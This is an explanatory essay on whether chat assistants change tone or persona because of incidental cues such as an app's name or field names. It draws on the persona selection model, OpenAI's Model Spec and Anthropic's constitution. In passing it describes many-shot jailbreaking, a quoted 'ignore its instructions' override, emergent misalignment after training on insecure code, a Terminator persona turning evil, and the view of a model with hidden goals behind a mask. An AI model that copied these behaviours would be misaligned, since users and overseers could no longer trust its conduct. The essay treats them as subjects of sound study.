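# Whether chat assistants shift tone or persona to match an application's theme without being told to

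## What counts as an uninstructed change of tone or persona

A chat assistant is a program that converses using a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people meet such assistants inside someone else's product, such as a bank's help window, a homework app or a game. The developer, the person or company that builds the product, gets the model from a model maker such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation and the user usually does not see. The system prompt may include directions about how to speak. It also tends to include details written for other purposes, such as the app's name, the names of data fields and today's date.

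These details are incidental cues. An uninstructed change of tone or persona is a change in how the assistant sounds or who it seems to be, caused by an incidental cue. A clear case would be a savings app with a pirate name whose assistant starts greeting people with "ahoy", though the developer never asked for it. No published controlled study appears to isolate the effect of an app's name, so most of the evidence comes from related cases: experiments with other incidental cues, studies of roles that researchers explicitly assigned, and documents in which companies describe the behaviour they want.

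### What the model receives

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the text format for its downloadable gpt-oss models, shows a model's input word for word. The input is one run of text that special markers divide into messages, each with one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. In the guide's main example, the system message contains the line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a setting for how hard the model should reason. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, which here is a single instruction, "Use a friendly tone", followed by definitions of functions the model can call. Those definitions include names like `get_current_weather` and `location`, and a comment that gives San Francisco as a sample value. When the model calls the function, the result comes back as another message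 with fields named `sunny` and `temperature`.

A model receives an instruction such as "Use a friendly tone" and a field name such as `sunny` as words in the same input, so the field name could affect the tone of a reply even though a programmer would treat the two differently. Only what is in the input can have this effect. An app's logo and app store listing have no effect unless the developer also writes the app's name into the prompt. If the developer's code replaces a variable with its value before sending the text, the model receives the value, not the variable's name.

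When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models rank them by role, with system instructions first, then developer instructions, then the user's, and tool output last. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, similarly says that Claude should treat instructions inside tool results and shared documents as information. These rankings determine which instructions take priority, but they don't settle whether a field called `doubloon_balance`, which contains no instruction, should affect the reply's tone or persona.

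Model makers also write system prompts for their own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page, every conversation in the Claude apps opens with one. It supplies facts about current models and products (an earlier version of the page gave the date as its example) and encourages some behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Updates to it do not reach developers who connect to the model directly, so the same model can start from different text in two products. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search off. Someone who tries a themed question in the consumer app therefore cannot be sure what else was in the input. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions that users can set preferences about tone, which puts the word "tone" in the model's input without requesting a particular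 tone.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model does not start with a voice of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how it usually gets one. The model is first pre-trained to continue books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model will continue a speech by Barack Obama in his style and a forum argument in the style of the people arguing. To make it act as an assistant, engineers format the input as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and let the model fill in the Assistant's lines. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request, so that another helpful answer became the likely continuation.

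Post-training changes the model itself. The model maker runs many such dialogues, reinforces answers that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful, and discourages inaccurate or harmful ones. This produces the default assistant persona, the helpful AI character that appears when the input specifies no other.

Defaults differ between models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the internal activity of three openly available models in their default state with their activity for a long list of roles and traits. It uses cosine similarity, which is high when two patterns of activity point in nearly the same direction. The default state of Google's Gemma was closest to traits like calm and methodical, Alibaba's Qwen to pensive and educational, and Meta's Llama to patient and diplomatic. For Qwen, "pirate" was among the roles least like the default, along with "poet" and "leviathan". A pirate voice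 from Qwen would therefore be a large, easily noticed shift, though the distance doesn't show how strong a cue would be needed to cause it. A shift also has to be judged against the particular model's default, since a diplomatic reply that is ordinary for Llama may be a departure for another model.

### Tone, persona and values

Tone is how a reply sounds, including its formality, warmth, humour, vocabulary and length. Persona is the character the reply seems to come from, with a name, traits, a claimed background and dispositions. Values are the things, above all honesty, that the assistant treats as important when it decides what to tell people and what to help with.

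An assistant's tone, persona and values can each change while the other two stay the same. If a bakery's ordering assistant goes from "Your order has not gone through" to "Oops, that order didn't make it!", only its tone has changed. If it keeps its plain register and honest advice but begins to introduce itself as Marta, the head baker, its persona has changed. If it keeps its original name and courteous voice but stops mentioning that the cheaper loaf contains nuts, because the shop wants to sell it, its values have changed, and a user might not notice for weeks.

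Some evidence suggests that a model's internal workings reflect part of this division. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They had it write short stories and answer emotional messages, both as the default assistant and as four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog). They then broke the model's internal activity into features, which are directions that tend to match a recognisable idea, and turned each feature up and down to see how the text changed. Some features made the register of replies more formal, childlike or gritty. Others added subject matter, such as heavy machinery or animals, and a few pulled a character back towards assistant-like behaviour.

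These groups appeared at different depths. At an early layer of the network, only 5 of the 108 features that survived filtering were tone features, compared with 48 of 225 at a middle layer. Subject-matter features peaked at a later layer, at 42 of 196. The assigned characters also kept a core of the default assistant's features, so playing a dog was more like adding to the assistant than replacing it. These results come from characters that the researchers assigned in a very small model, though they confirmed the main findings on a Llama model. The results still suggest that an app's nautical theme could lead an assistant to mention nautical objects without adopting a nautical voice.

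OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish tone from values when describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows context alone to shift tone and style but requires explicit instructions for changes in truthfulness and objectivity. Anthropic hopes that Claude will adapt its tone while its core identity stays the same.

### The range of cues

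The details in a prompt run from outright directions to background data. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is:

1. an explicit instruction, such as "talk like a pirate";
2. a role label, such as "you are the assistant for a children's app";
3. the app's name;
4. the names of fields and variables;
5. a date or a location.

The order follows how directly the words bear on the assistant's manner. Whether the effects get smaller in the same order has to be tested, and there will be exceptions. For example, the date 25 December may well change a greeting more than an app name like "TaskList" does.

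Role labels are the awkward case. Taken literally, a role label describes a job and gives no orders, yet model makers want their models to find orders in it. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of a developer message that describes the assistant as an agent for a recipe app. A user asks for sports news. OpenAI wants the assistant to decline and steer back to cooking, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions, although the developer never mentioned sport. In another example the label is "car salesbot", and a user tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. OpenAI files this under conflicts with the developer's "implicit instructions". (The company has revised the document since, as recently as August 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model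 Release Notes*.)

Both examples concern what the assistant will do rather than how it sounds, but similar reasoning applies to voice. Someone hired to answer questions for a children's app would use short words and avoid swearing from the first day, and the employer would be annoyed to have to ask. This is an implied instruction, meaning a wish about manner that nobody stated but a reasonable reader would infer from context. The same reader probably wouldn't infer that the new employee should giggle or adopt a character's name. So a single label can imply an instruction about vocabulary without implying one about persona.

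Even explicit instructions can imply changes they don't state. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the default against swearing. Anthropic says developers, whom it calls "operators", can give Claude instructions, a persona or information. "You are the assistant for a children's app" could count as any of the three.

In the experiments by Danilov and colleagues, the system prompt that set up a character was just "You are X". Of the features they measured between conversational turns, they kept only those that stayed active when they changed the prompt to the command "Respond as X", so those features do not distinguish a description from an order. "You are a dog" is very close to an instruction, so a finding that it changes a model's replies is weak evidence about what a dog-themed app name would do.

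### One budgeting app, four system prompts

The system prompt for a hypothetical budgeting app first describes the model as the assistant in a budgeting app, then gives the app's name and lists the user's account data. The developer writes four versions of this prompt.

| Version | App name | Field names | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Clearbook | `account_balance`, `savings_goal` | none |
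| Themed name | Black Flag Budget | `account_balance`, `savings_goal` | none |
| Themed fields | Clearbook | `doubloon_balance`, `treasure_goal` | none |
| Instructed | Clearbook | `account_balance`, `savings_goal` | "Talk like a pirate." |

The user asks the same question each time: why did I pay a £15 overdraft fee, and how do I avoid another?

A reply with no shift might read: "Your balance fell to −£42 on Tuesday, so the bank charged its £15 overdraft fee. A low-balance alert at £50 would give you time to move money." A tone shift keeps the facts and the speaker but changes the style: "Choppy waters on Tuesday! Your balance dipped to −£42, so the bank charged its £15 overdraft fee. Set an alert at £50 and you'll spot the next squall early." A persona shift changes the speaker, in this case to a captain with a name and a past: "Captain Redbeard here, thirty years at sea and never a debt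 unpaid. The bank took £15 from ye on Tuesday." If the captain also suggested hiding money from the bank, the values would have shifted too.

Some replies are borderline. An assistant given themed fields that writes "your doubloon balance is −42" may only be repeating the label it received, which should not count as a shift on its own. Thick pirate dialect is harder to classify when the assistant doesn't give itself a name, because the dialect itself suggests a character. Asking the assistant who it is would help show whether it has adopted a persona.

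One reply per version would prove little, because models pick their words partly at random and the same prompt gives different replies on different runs. A matched-prompt test, which compares replies to prompts identical except for one detail, would run each version many times and compare rates:

effect of the name = P(pirate tone | themed name) − P(pirate tone | plain)

The same subtraction gives the effect of the field names and the effect of the instruction. The size of the other two effects can then be compared with that of the instruction.

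There are three competing explanations of what the themed versions would do. The first is that the model infers from everything in the input which character is speaking, an idea that Marks and colleagues develop as the persona selection model. The second is that model makers have trained their assistants to adapt their manner to the setting, as a sensible new employee would. The third involves neither character nor judgement. Instead, pirate words make other pirate words more likely, or training has left a habit of playing along with a theme. The disagreement is about whether incidental cues change replies at all, whether the change is limited to tone or extends to persona and values, and how an uninstructed shift differs from what "talk like a pirate" produces.

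## The view that the model infers which character is speaking

To continue a story, a language model needs some representation of the people in it. Marks and colleagues give the example of Linda, who asks her former coworker David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To complete the story, in which David writes her a lukewarm reference, a model has to keep track of what he wants and what she doesn't know. Under the persona selection model, the assistant in a chat app is another such character. If that is right, a pirate-themed name could change how an assistant sounds because the name is a clue about who is talking.

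### The four premises

Marks and colleagues state the view in four steps.

1. Pre-training teaches the model a probability distribution over personas. This includes many guesses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training acts as evidence about that character. When the model maker trains on an input and an output, versions of the Assistant that would have given that output become more probable, and versions that would have answered differently become less so.
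3. After post-training there is still a spread of possible Assistants. Chance and the information in a particular conversation both affect which one appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves, so a good way to predict a reply is to ask what the Assistant would do.

An app's theme matters under the third premise. Marks and colleagues give the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, and the model then agrees to a real one. In their view, the invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

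They also do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in every context, or that the model always stays in character and portrays the character well. Post-training can teach new abilities too. For example, no character in a novel knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it.

The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues do not claim it as their own. They credit Andreas (2022) and an essay by janus (2022). In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas pointed out that the internet as a whole is incoherent, but a single document is usually coherent because one author with beliefs and goals wrote it. A model starts with no particular set of beliefs, and the opening of a document then narrows down what a hypothetical author believes, wants and intends.

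*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares a chat assistant to someone who plays 20 questions without ever choosing an object. The player only has to give answers that fit some object, and each answer rules out some of the objects that remain. Similarly, the assistant keeps a set of possible characters open, and each line of text narrows the set. The paper adds that the characters need not be explicitly represented inside the model. Marks and colleagues go further on this point, since part of their evidence comes from a model's internal activity.

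### What this implies for an app's name

Marks and colleagues neither discuss nor test app names. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to doing so when it notes that the version of the Assistant a user gets can depend on the system prompt. Otherwise, the extension from personas to themed apps is inferred from the third premise.

A formula makes the inference precise:

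P(reply | context) = Σ P(reply | persona, context) × P(persona | context), summed over personas

The first factor is how probable the reply is if a given persona is speaking. The second is how probable that persona is, given everything in the input. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula, with "latent concepts" in place of personas.

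Suppose there are only two possible speakers in the budgeting app, a plain one and a playful one who enjoys a theme. A cue changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(cue | playful speaker) / P(cue | plain speaker)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a playful speaker starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a name like Black Flag Budget is six times as likely to appear with a playful speaker as with a plain one, the odds become 6 to 19, or 24%. If the sentence "Talk like a pirate" is a thousand times as likely with a playful speaker, the odds instead become 1,000 to 19, or about 98%.

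| What the prompt contains | Ratio | Playful speaker, if the start is 5% | Playful speaker, if the start is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Themed name | 6 | 24% | 3% |
| Themed name and themed fields, if independent | 36 | 65% | 15% |
| "Talk like a pirate" | 1,000 | 98% | 83% |

Only the ratio matters, so a very unusual name has no effect if it is equally unusual for both speakers. The third row of the table probably overstates the evidence, because a developer who chose a pirate name for the app is likely to choose pirate field names too, whichever character is speaking. Once the model has the app's name, a field called `doubloon_balance` adds less evidence than its own ratio suggests.

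The last column shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point. If post-training has made the playful speaker very improbable, the same name raises its probability to only 3%, and an experimenter with a few dozen replies could easily miss the effect. The persona selection model predicts that a themed name should push replies in a particular direction, but not how far, so a null result from a small test would not refute it.

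Suppose the playful speaker uses pirate talk in half of its replies and the plain speaker never does. The themed name then raises the rate of pirate talk from 2.5% to 12%, and a matched-prompt test would measure an effect of 9.5 percentage points. For the explicit instruction, the same arithmetic gives only 49%, which is too low because a plain speaker would also obey a direct command. An instruction therefore affects both factors of the formula, by making a playful speaker more probable and by changing what every speaker says.

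The view also implies that a change of character would affect more than tone, because traits occur together in the people who appear in the model's training text. If a themed name makes a sea captain more probable, the captain's vocabulary should arrive along with some of his opinions, his memories and perhaps his ignorance of modern banking.

### Whether real models follow this arithmetic

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, without training them further. Their main tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with similar-sized Qwen and Gemma models as a check. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges that asked whether a given statement is something the model would say. The answers all fitted one persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured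 how likely the model was to give a matching answer to a new question.

As the examples accumulated, the probability barely moved at first, rose steeply around the halfway mark and then levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because equal additions to the logarithm of the odds change the probability most when it is near 50%. The researchers also pushed the model's internal activity towards the persona, which in their account changes the starting odds. The effects of this change and of the examples added up as expected. Across the five sets of persona questions, their fitted formula predicted held-out probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98.

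Later examples had less effect than earlier ones. If the same is true of themed details, the tenth nautical field name would add very little to the first nine.

This is good evidence that persona-like behaviour in an unmodified chat model can respond to context as the formula describes. However, the context was very unlike an app's theme, because each example showed the model exactly how the speaker answers that sort of question, while an app's name shows no behaviour. The replies were also limited to "Yes" or "No", so the experiment provides no evidence about voice.

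Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for evidence that a network represents the probabilities of different possibilities internally. They trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences, such as rolls of dice with various biases, where the correct Bayesian answer is known. In the middle layers, a model's internal state was close to a weighted blend of directions, one for each die, and the weights matched the probability that each die had produced the rolls so far. When they applied the method to an instruction-tuned language model and the persona questions of Bigelow and colleagues, the weights again changed with the evidence as probabilities would. This result can't be checked exactly because nobody knows that model's true starting odds.

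A small model could often still predict well for dice unlike any in its training, but it used a nearly separate set of internal directions to do so. A chat assistant may therefore be doing something other than weighing familiar characters when a theme has no counterpart in its training data, though a pirate theme does have one.

### Results that required extra training

The most striking support comes from experiments in which training a model on something narrow changed its behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues describe two such experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025). In one, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states. The link is that a person who uses those names probably lived when the country had 38 states.

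In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the original film takes place, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. A date is among the weakest cues an app can contain, yet here it reversed a character's values. But the researchers had already put the model into the role of a Terminator, so the date only had to determine which of two well-known versions of the character it played. A budgeting assistant doesn't have two such versions.

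An earlier experiment comes closest to testing the effect of an app's name. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with a habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code, and Quokka always says it is helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained base models on descriptions of these habits, with no examples of Pangolin answering in German. They then gave the model a question along with a chatbot's name and checked whether its answer matched the description.

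It worked only under certain conditions. When the training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, against 2% with no training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from training. The best score was 9%, though with one prompt GPT-3 answered in German most of the time.

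So a name can bring out a manner of speaking that the prompt never mentions, if the model was trained on enough varied descriptions of that name. An app that shares its name with a famous fictional butler might get a butler's voice this way. An invented name like Black Flag Budget has no such descriptions, so any effect would have to come from looser associations. Berglund and colleagues also used base models from 2020 and 2023 that had not been trained to act as assistants, and the average success rate was low even in the setup that worked.

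Marks and colleagues describe models that began to express a wish to harm people after being trained to slip vulnerabilities into simple programs. In their interpretation, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a user's code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and the training makes all of these traits more probable. The wider change does not occur when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request shows only that the speaker follows instructions.

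The explanation came after the finding and might have fit the opposite finding equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the model had stayed friendly, one could have said it correctly inferred a careless programmer. The result with the bird names is less open to this objection, because very few living people use those names.

If the reasoning holds, an "ahoy" that the developer asked for reveals little about the speaker, but one that nobody asked for is evidence of a playful speaker. That evidence stays in the conversation for every later reply, so an uninstructed shift might reinforce itself. None of the studies in this group tested this.

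All of these models had extra training that no ordinary developer would give them. The results show that a model can treat small details as evidence about a speaker, but they don't show how often a deployed assistant does so with the details in its system prompt.

### Models as released

Some of Marks and colleagues' examples involve models with no extra training. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's message. The model produced a closing quotation mark, some brackets and the settings of a Jupyter notebook (a file format that mixes code and text) rather than a poem. It had continued the sentence as though it were stored in such a file. So even after post-training, the model's output depends on what sort of document the input resembles. Apps normally supply the markers, so this example is limited evidence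 about apps.

A second case did occur inside the chat format. When a user's whole message was `{prompt}`, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently from a program that connects to Anthropic's models. Curly brackets mark the parts of a template that the developer's code should fill in, so a bug could send exactly this message to a real assistant. Marks and colleagues think the model stopped playing the Assistant altogether. The case shows that a variable name can change a reply dramatically, though it did so here because it resembled code, not because it suggested a theme.

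The case most like a themed app is a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business. It told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many human characters in the training data, and a uniformed employee is a natural character for a shop. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when someone simply asked why humans crave sugar. Without a matched conversation outside the shop, there is no way to tell how much the setting contributed to the claim about the blazer.

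### Evidence from inside the network

If the Assistant is one of the characters that a model learned in pre-training, the model should represent it in the same terms as the others. Researchers have found considerable overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an internal feature that is active in stories about people panicking is also active when the Assistant is threatened with shutdown. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophancy". Training, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shift the model along these directions. This is the most useful of these findings for themed apps because it suggests that very different inputs could change a persona through the same mechanism.

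Later studies agree that these directions come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at many points during pre-training and found that even early ones could steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can read emotional content from a base model's activity as accurately as from that of its instruction-tuned version. The Assistant Axis, the direction that separates assistant-like characters from others, also exists in base models.

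Post-training changes how strongly a persona affects a model's answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured the effects of 57 persona attributes on three tasks before and after post-training. The average effect afterwards was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its original size, depending on the model, and the effects generally kept their direction. In OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the contrasts between genders shrank in all three tasks. Post-training therefore may not affect every theme equally, and a model might become more responsive to a nautical cue but less responsive to a childish one.

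Marks and colleagues warn that all evidence of this kind may make their view look better supported than it is. The tools for reading a network's activity may work best on representations from pre-training, because those match familiar human concepts. If post-training also creates stranger representations, researchers would tend to miss them. Researchers have found some features specific to post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one study, but they cannot use the same tools to find out how many they missed.

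### Four versions of the view

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character fully accounts for the model's behavior, or whether the trained model has goals or habits of its own that can override the character. They describe a range of possibilities without applying them to themed apps, but each suggests that a theme would have a different effect.

On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral engine that simulates characters and has no goals of its own. A theme could then affect the output only by making some characters more likely than others. A pirate name on a budgeting app should have a modest effect, because many serious companies have playful names, and whichever character appears should be consistent. A looser version of the view allows for simple additions such as a content filter, so the assistant might talk like a pirate with the swearing filtered out.

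The router view adds a small mechanism that chooses among personas. Post-training might create this mechanism unintentionally. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged. It has several personas, estimates how bored the user is and switches persona when boredom gets too high. In a themed app, such a router would choose whichever persona had earned the most reward in similar settings, even if another were more typical of the theme. The voice might also change partway through a conversation while the theme stayed the same. Because the router is crude, its choices could be odd in an app unlike anything in post-training.

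The shoggoth view is named after an alien monster that is often drawn online wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. This gives almost no basis for predicting whether the Assistant will match an app's theme, even for someone who knows the character well.

On the narrative view, the model simulates a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. Pirate stories have mutinies and reversals of fortune, so a long conversation with Black Flag Budget might grow steadily more dramatic, with the assistant treating every late payment as a sign of coming disaster, even though nothing in its own personality would lead it to do so. Testing only the first reply would miss this change.

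The available observations do not show which of these views is correct. The notebook example counts against the strongest shoggoth view, since the model showed no sign of its own purposes once the chat format was gone. A coin-flip test counts against the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor. Researchers wrote a message in which a user would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They cut the message off at "it came up" and had the model continue it. The model chose heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while over many variants of the test its base model typically gave both about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. All four views can fit this result with slight adjustments.

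### A new character or the same one adapting

In a shorter statement of the theory, Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that personas explain everything, or that the theory will stay accurate as post-training grows. Post-training expanded greatly during 2025, and they think the theory still predicted behaviour as well as before, though they present this as an intuition and give no measurement.

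The theory can also explain cases that don't seem to fit it. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a believable character and failed. They may be right, but then a strange reply in a themed app could count as a different persona, an unlikely sample from the usual distribution or a failed attempt to portray the normal Assistant. Simple word association, which researchers call semantic leakage, could produce many of the same replies.

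The most serious rival view is that the Assistant remains the same character and only changes how it speaks to suit the theme, as a nurse speaks differently to a frightened child and to a surgeon. In terms of the formula, P(persona | context) might hardly change while P(reply | persona, context) changes a lot. The 12% rate of pirate talk in the budgeting example could come from a playful speaker who is present 24% of the time and uses it in half of its replies, or equally from a single speaker who is always present and uses it in 12% of them. Counting replies cannot distinguish these explanations. Danilov and colleagues found that assigned characters keep a core of the default assistant's features, which fits the single-speaker view fairly well.

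Some later work assumes this view. *R²A* (2026), a method for controlling personas, separates selecting a persona from expressing it in a reply. It assumes that a persona description affects the reply only through the persona it selects. The assumption may be useful for engineering, but a method that relies on it cannot test it.

A better test would check for traits that serve no purpose in the app. An assistant that merely adapts its tone might joke about treasure, but it should still say it is an AI when asked where it grew up. If the model has instead inferred that a captain is speaking, it should name a birthplace and might be unsure what an overdraft is. The model trained on bird names showed a trait of this kind when it gave the wrong number of states, which no one would do just to suit an audience. No one appears to have run an equivalent test on an ordinary assistant with a themed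 name. An assistant that merely adapts must still have learned that a joke suits a game but not a bereavement service, most likely in post-training.

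## The view that models are trained to read the setting

On this view, model makers use post-training to teach assistants which manner suits which app. A well-trained assistant treats the details in a system prompt as evidence of what the developer wants and acts on them without being told to. Much of the support for this view comes from documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they want their models to behave, so it is better evidence of the companies' intentions than of the models' behaviour.

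### Defaults that context can switch off

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority, which determines what can override it.

| Level | Where it comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules |
| Developer | The developer, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; for a default, also an explicit instruction from the developer |
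| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; for a default, also an explicit instruction from the user |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Any instruction from a developer or user, explicit or implicit |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the assistant's own earlier messages | Not binding unless a higher level grants it authority |

The guideline level matters most for themed apps because context can override a guideline, while a user-level default changes only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI says this override can come from contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history. The company prefers to put as many of its instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic.

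Its example is a user who asks for a realistic pirate, which lifts the default against swearing. OpenAI (2025) used the same example in the February 2025 edition. The example supports theme matching less than it seems to, because the user asked for a pirate and the model has to infer only the swearing. With an app named Black Flag Budget, the model would have to infer the pirate too. Lifting a default against something also isn't a reason to do it. A nautical setting might make "damn" acceptable, but the assistant would still need a reason to say it.

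The default against swearing is a guideline, and OpenAI says guidelines also settle questions such as whether a coding request should get a full explanation or just working code. Some of what people would call personality ranked above guidelines in the older text, which had whole user-level sections on loving humanity and being curious, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). On paper, then, a gloomy theme could have overridden the default against swearing but could not have made the assistant incurious.

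A separate root-level rule requires the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. OpenAI applies this even when there is no system prompt. In one example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI wants the model to reply that some people believe and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. It marks a flat "no" as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent listening with a child. That possibility changes how frank the reply is as well as how it sounds, even though nobody mentioned a child. This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's requirement that changes in truthfulness be explicitly instructed.

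OpenAI's sample replies for apps with a role label are much plainer. The recipe agent declines the question about sport without sounding like a chef, and the car salesbot answers the $1 offer with "Sorry, I can't do that" and no sales patter. Both examples show refusals, so OpenAI had little reason to give the replies a distinctive voice. They are still consistent with an assistant that takes its job from the label and keeps its own way of speaking.

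OpenAI also says the assistant should not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess, and state its assumptions or ask for clarification. For an app whose name could mean several things, a plain, friendly reply is the robust answer.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to thezvi, the order of authority is essentially unchanged, and context can still override a guideline.

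The bigger change for tone is that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. In 2025 it had defended written defaults by arguing that working out the right style from general principles each time would be impractical for a model and would make it less predictable. The company now wants style to follow each user's preferences, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Those preferences vary with language, culture and the individual, and OpenAI treats feedback and context as evidence of them. It therefore relies more on the model's ability to read a setting than it did a year earlier.

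But these are the user's preferences, and the developer chooses the app's name, so the name is only indirect evidence about users. Someone who picked a pirate-themed budgeting app over a plain one probably doesn't mind the theme, but someone whose employer picked it may mind it a great deal.

OpenAI says that a model that follows only the literal words fails in the cases nobody foresaw, where people most need it, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. The new subsection on considering context carefully is meant to avoid both problems. thezvi discusses an example in which a user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant about it without asking.

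In another example, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get a balanced account. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the rule, a user or developer can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. By this standard, a nautical greeting in Black Flag Budget seems acceptable, but a captain's opinions about banks do not. Neither Model Spec example concerns tone, though, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. He also objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. If he is right, a change that OpenAI describes as stylistic also removed some written protection for the assistant's character.

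### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate values and judgment in Claude over giving it strict rules, because rules don't anticipate every situation. It compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals instead of handing them a checklist. So when a developer's prompt doesn't cover a case, Claude should act within the spirit of the prompt. It should also adapt its tone to the setting while keeping its character and values stable.

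This is a very direct statement of the view, since it makes the setting itself a reason to change tone. It also limits the change. A bakery's assistant that becomes chattier is doing what Anthropic asks, but the setting alone doesn't justify calling itself Marta when no developer gave it that persona.

Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate than having it follow rules. No rule tells a developer whether Black Flag Budget will get nautical replies, so the only way to find out is to try it.

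Anthropic distrusts narrow rules partly because, as it currently understands training, teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's broader picture of who Claude is. This reason also connects the view to persona selection. For example, Anthropic fears that training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person, would give the model a picture of itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person. Training in tone matching might likewise give a model a picture of itself as attentive to people, or as playing along with whatever surrounds it. In the second case, training an intended skill would cause the unintended changes of character that Marks and colleagues describe.

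### From intentions to behaviour

The constitution plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. OpenAI said again in October 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

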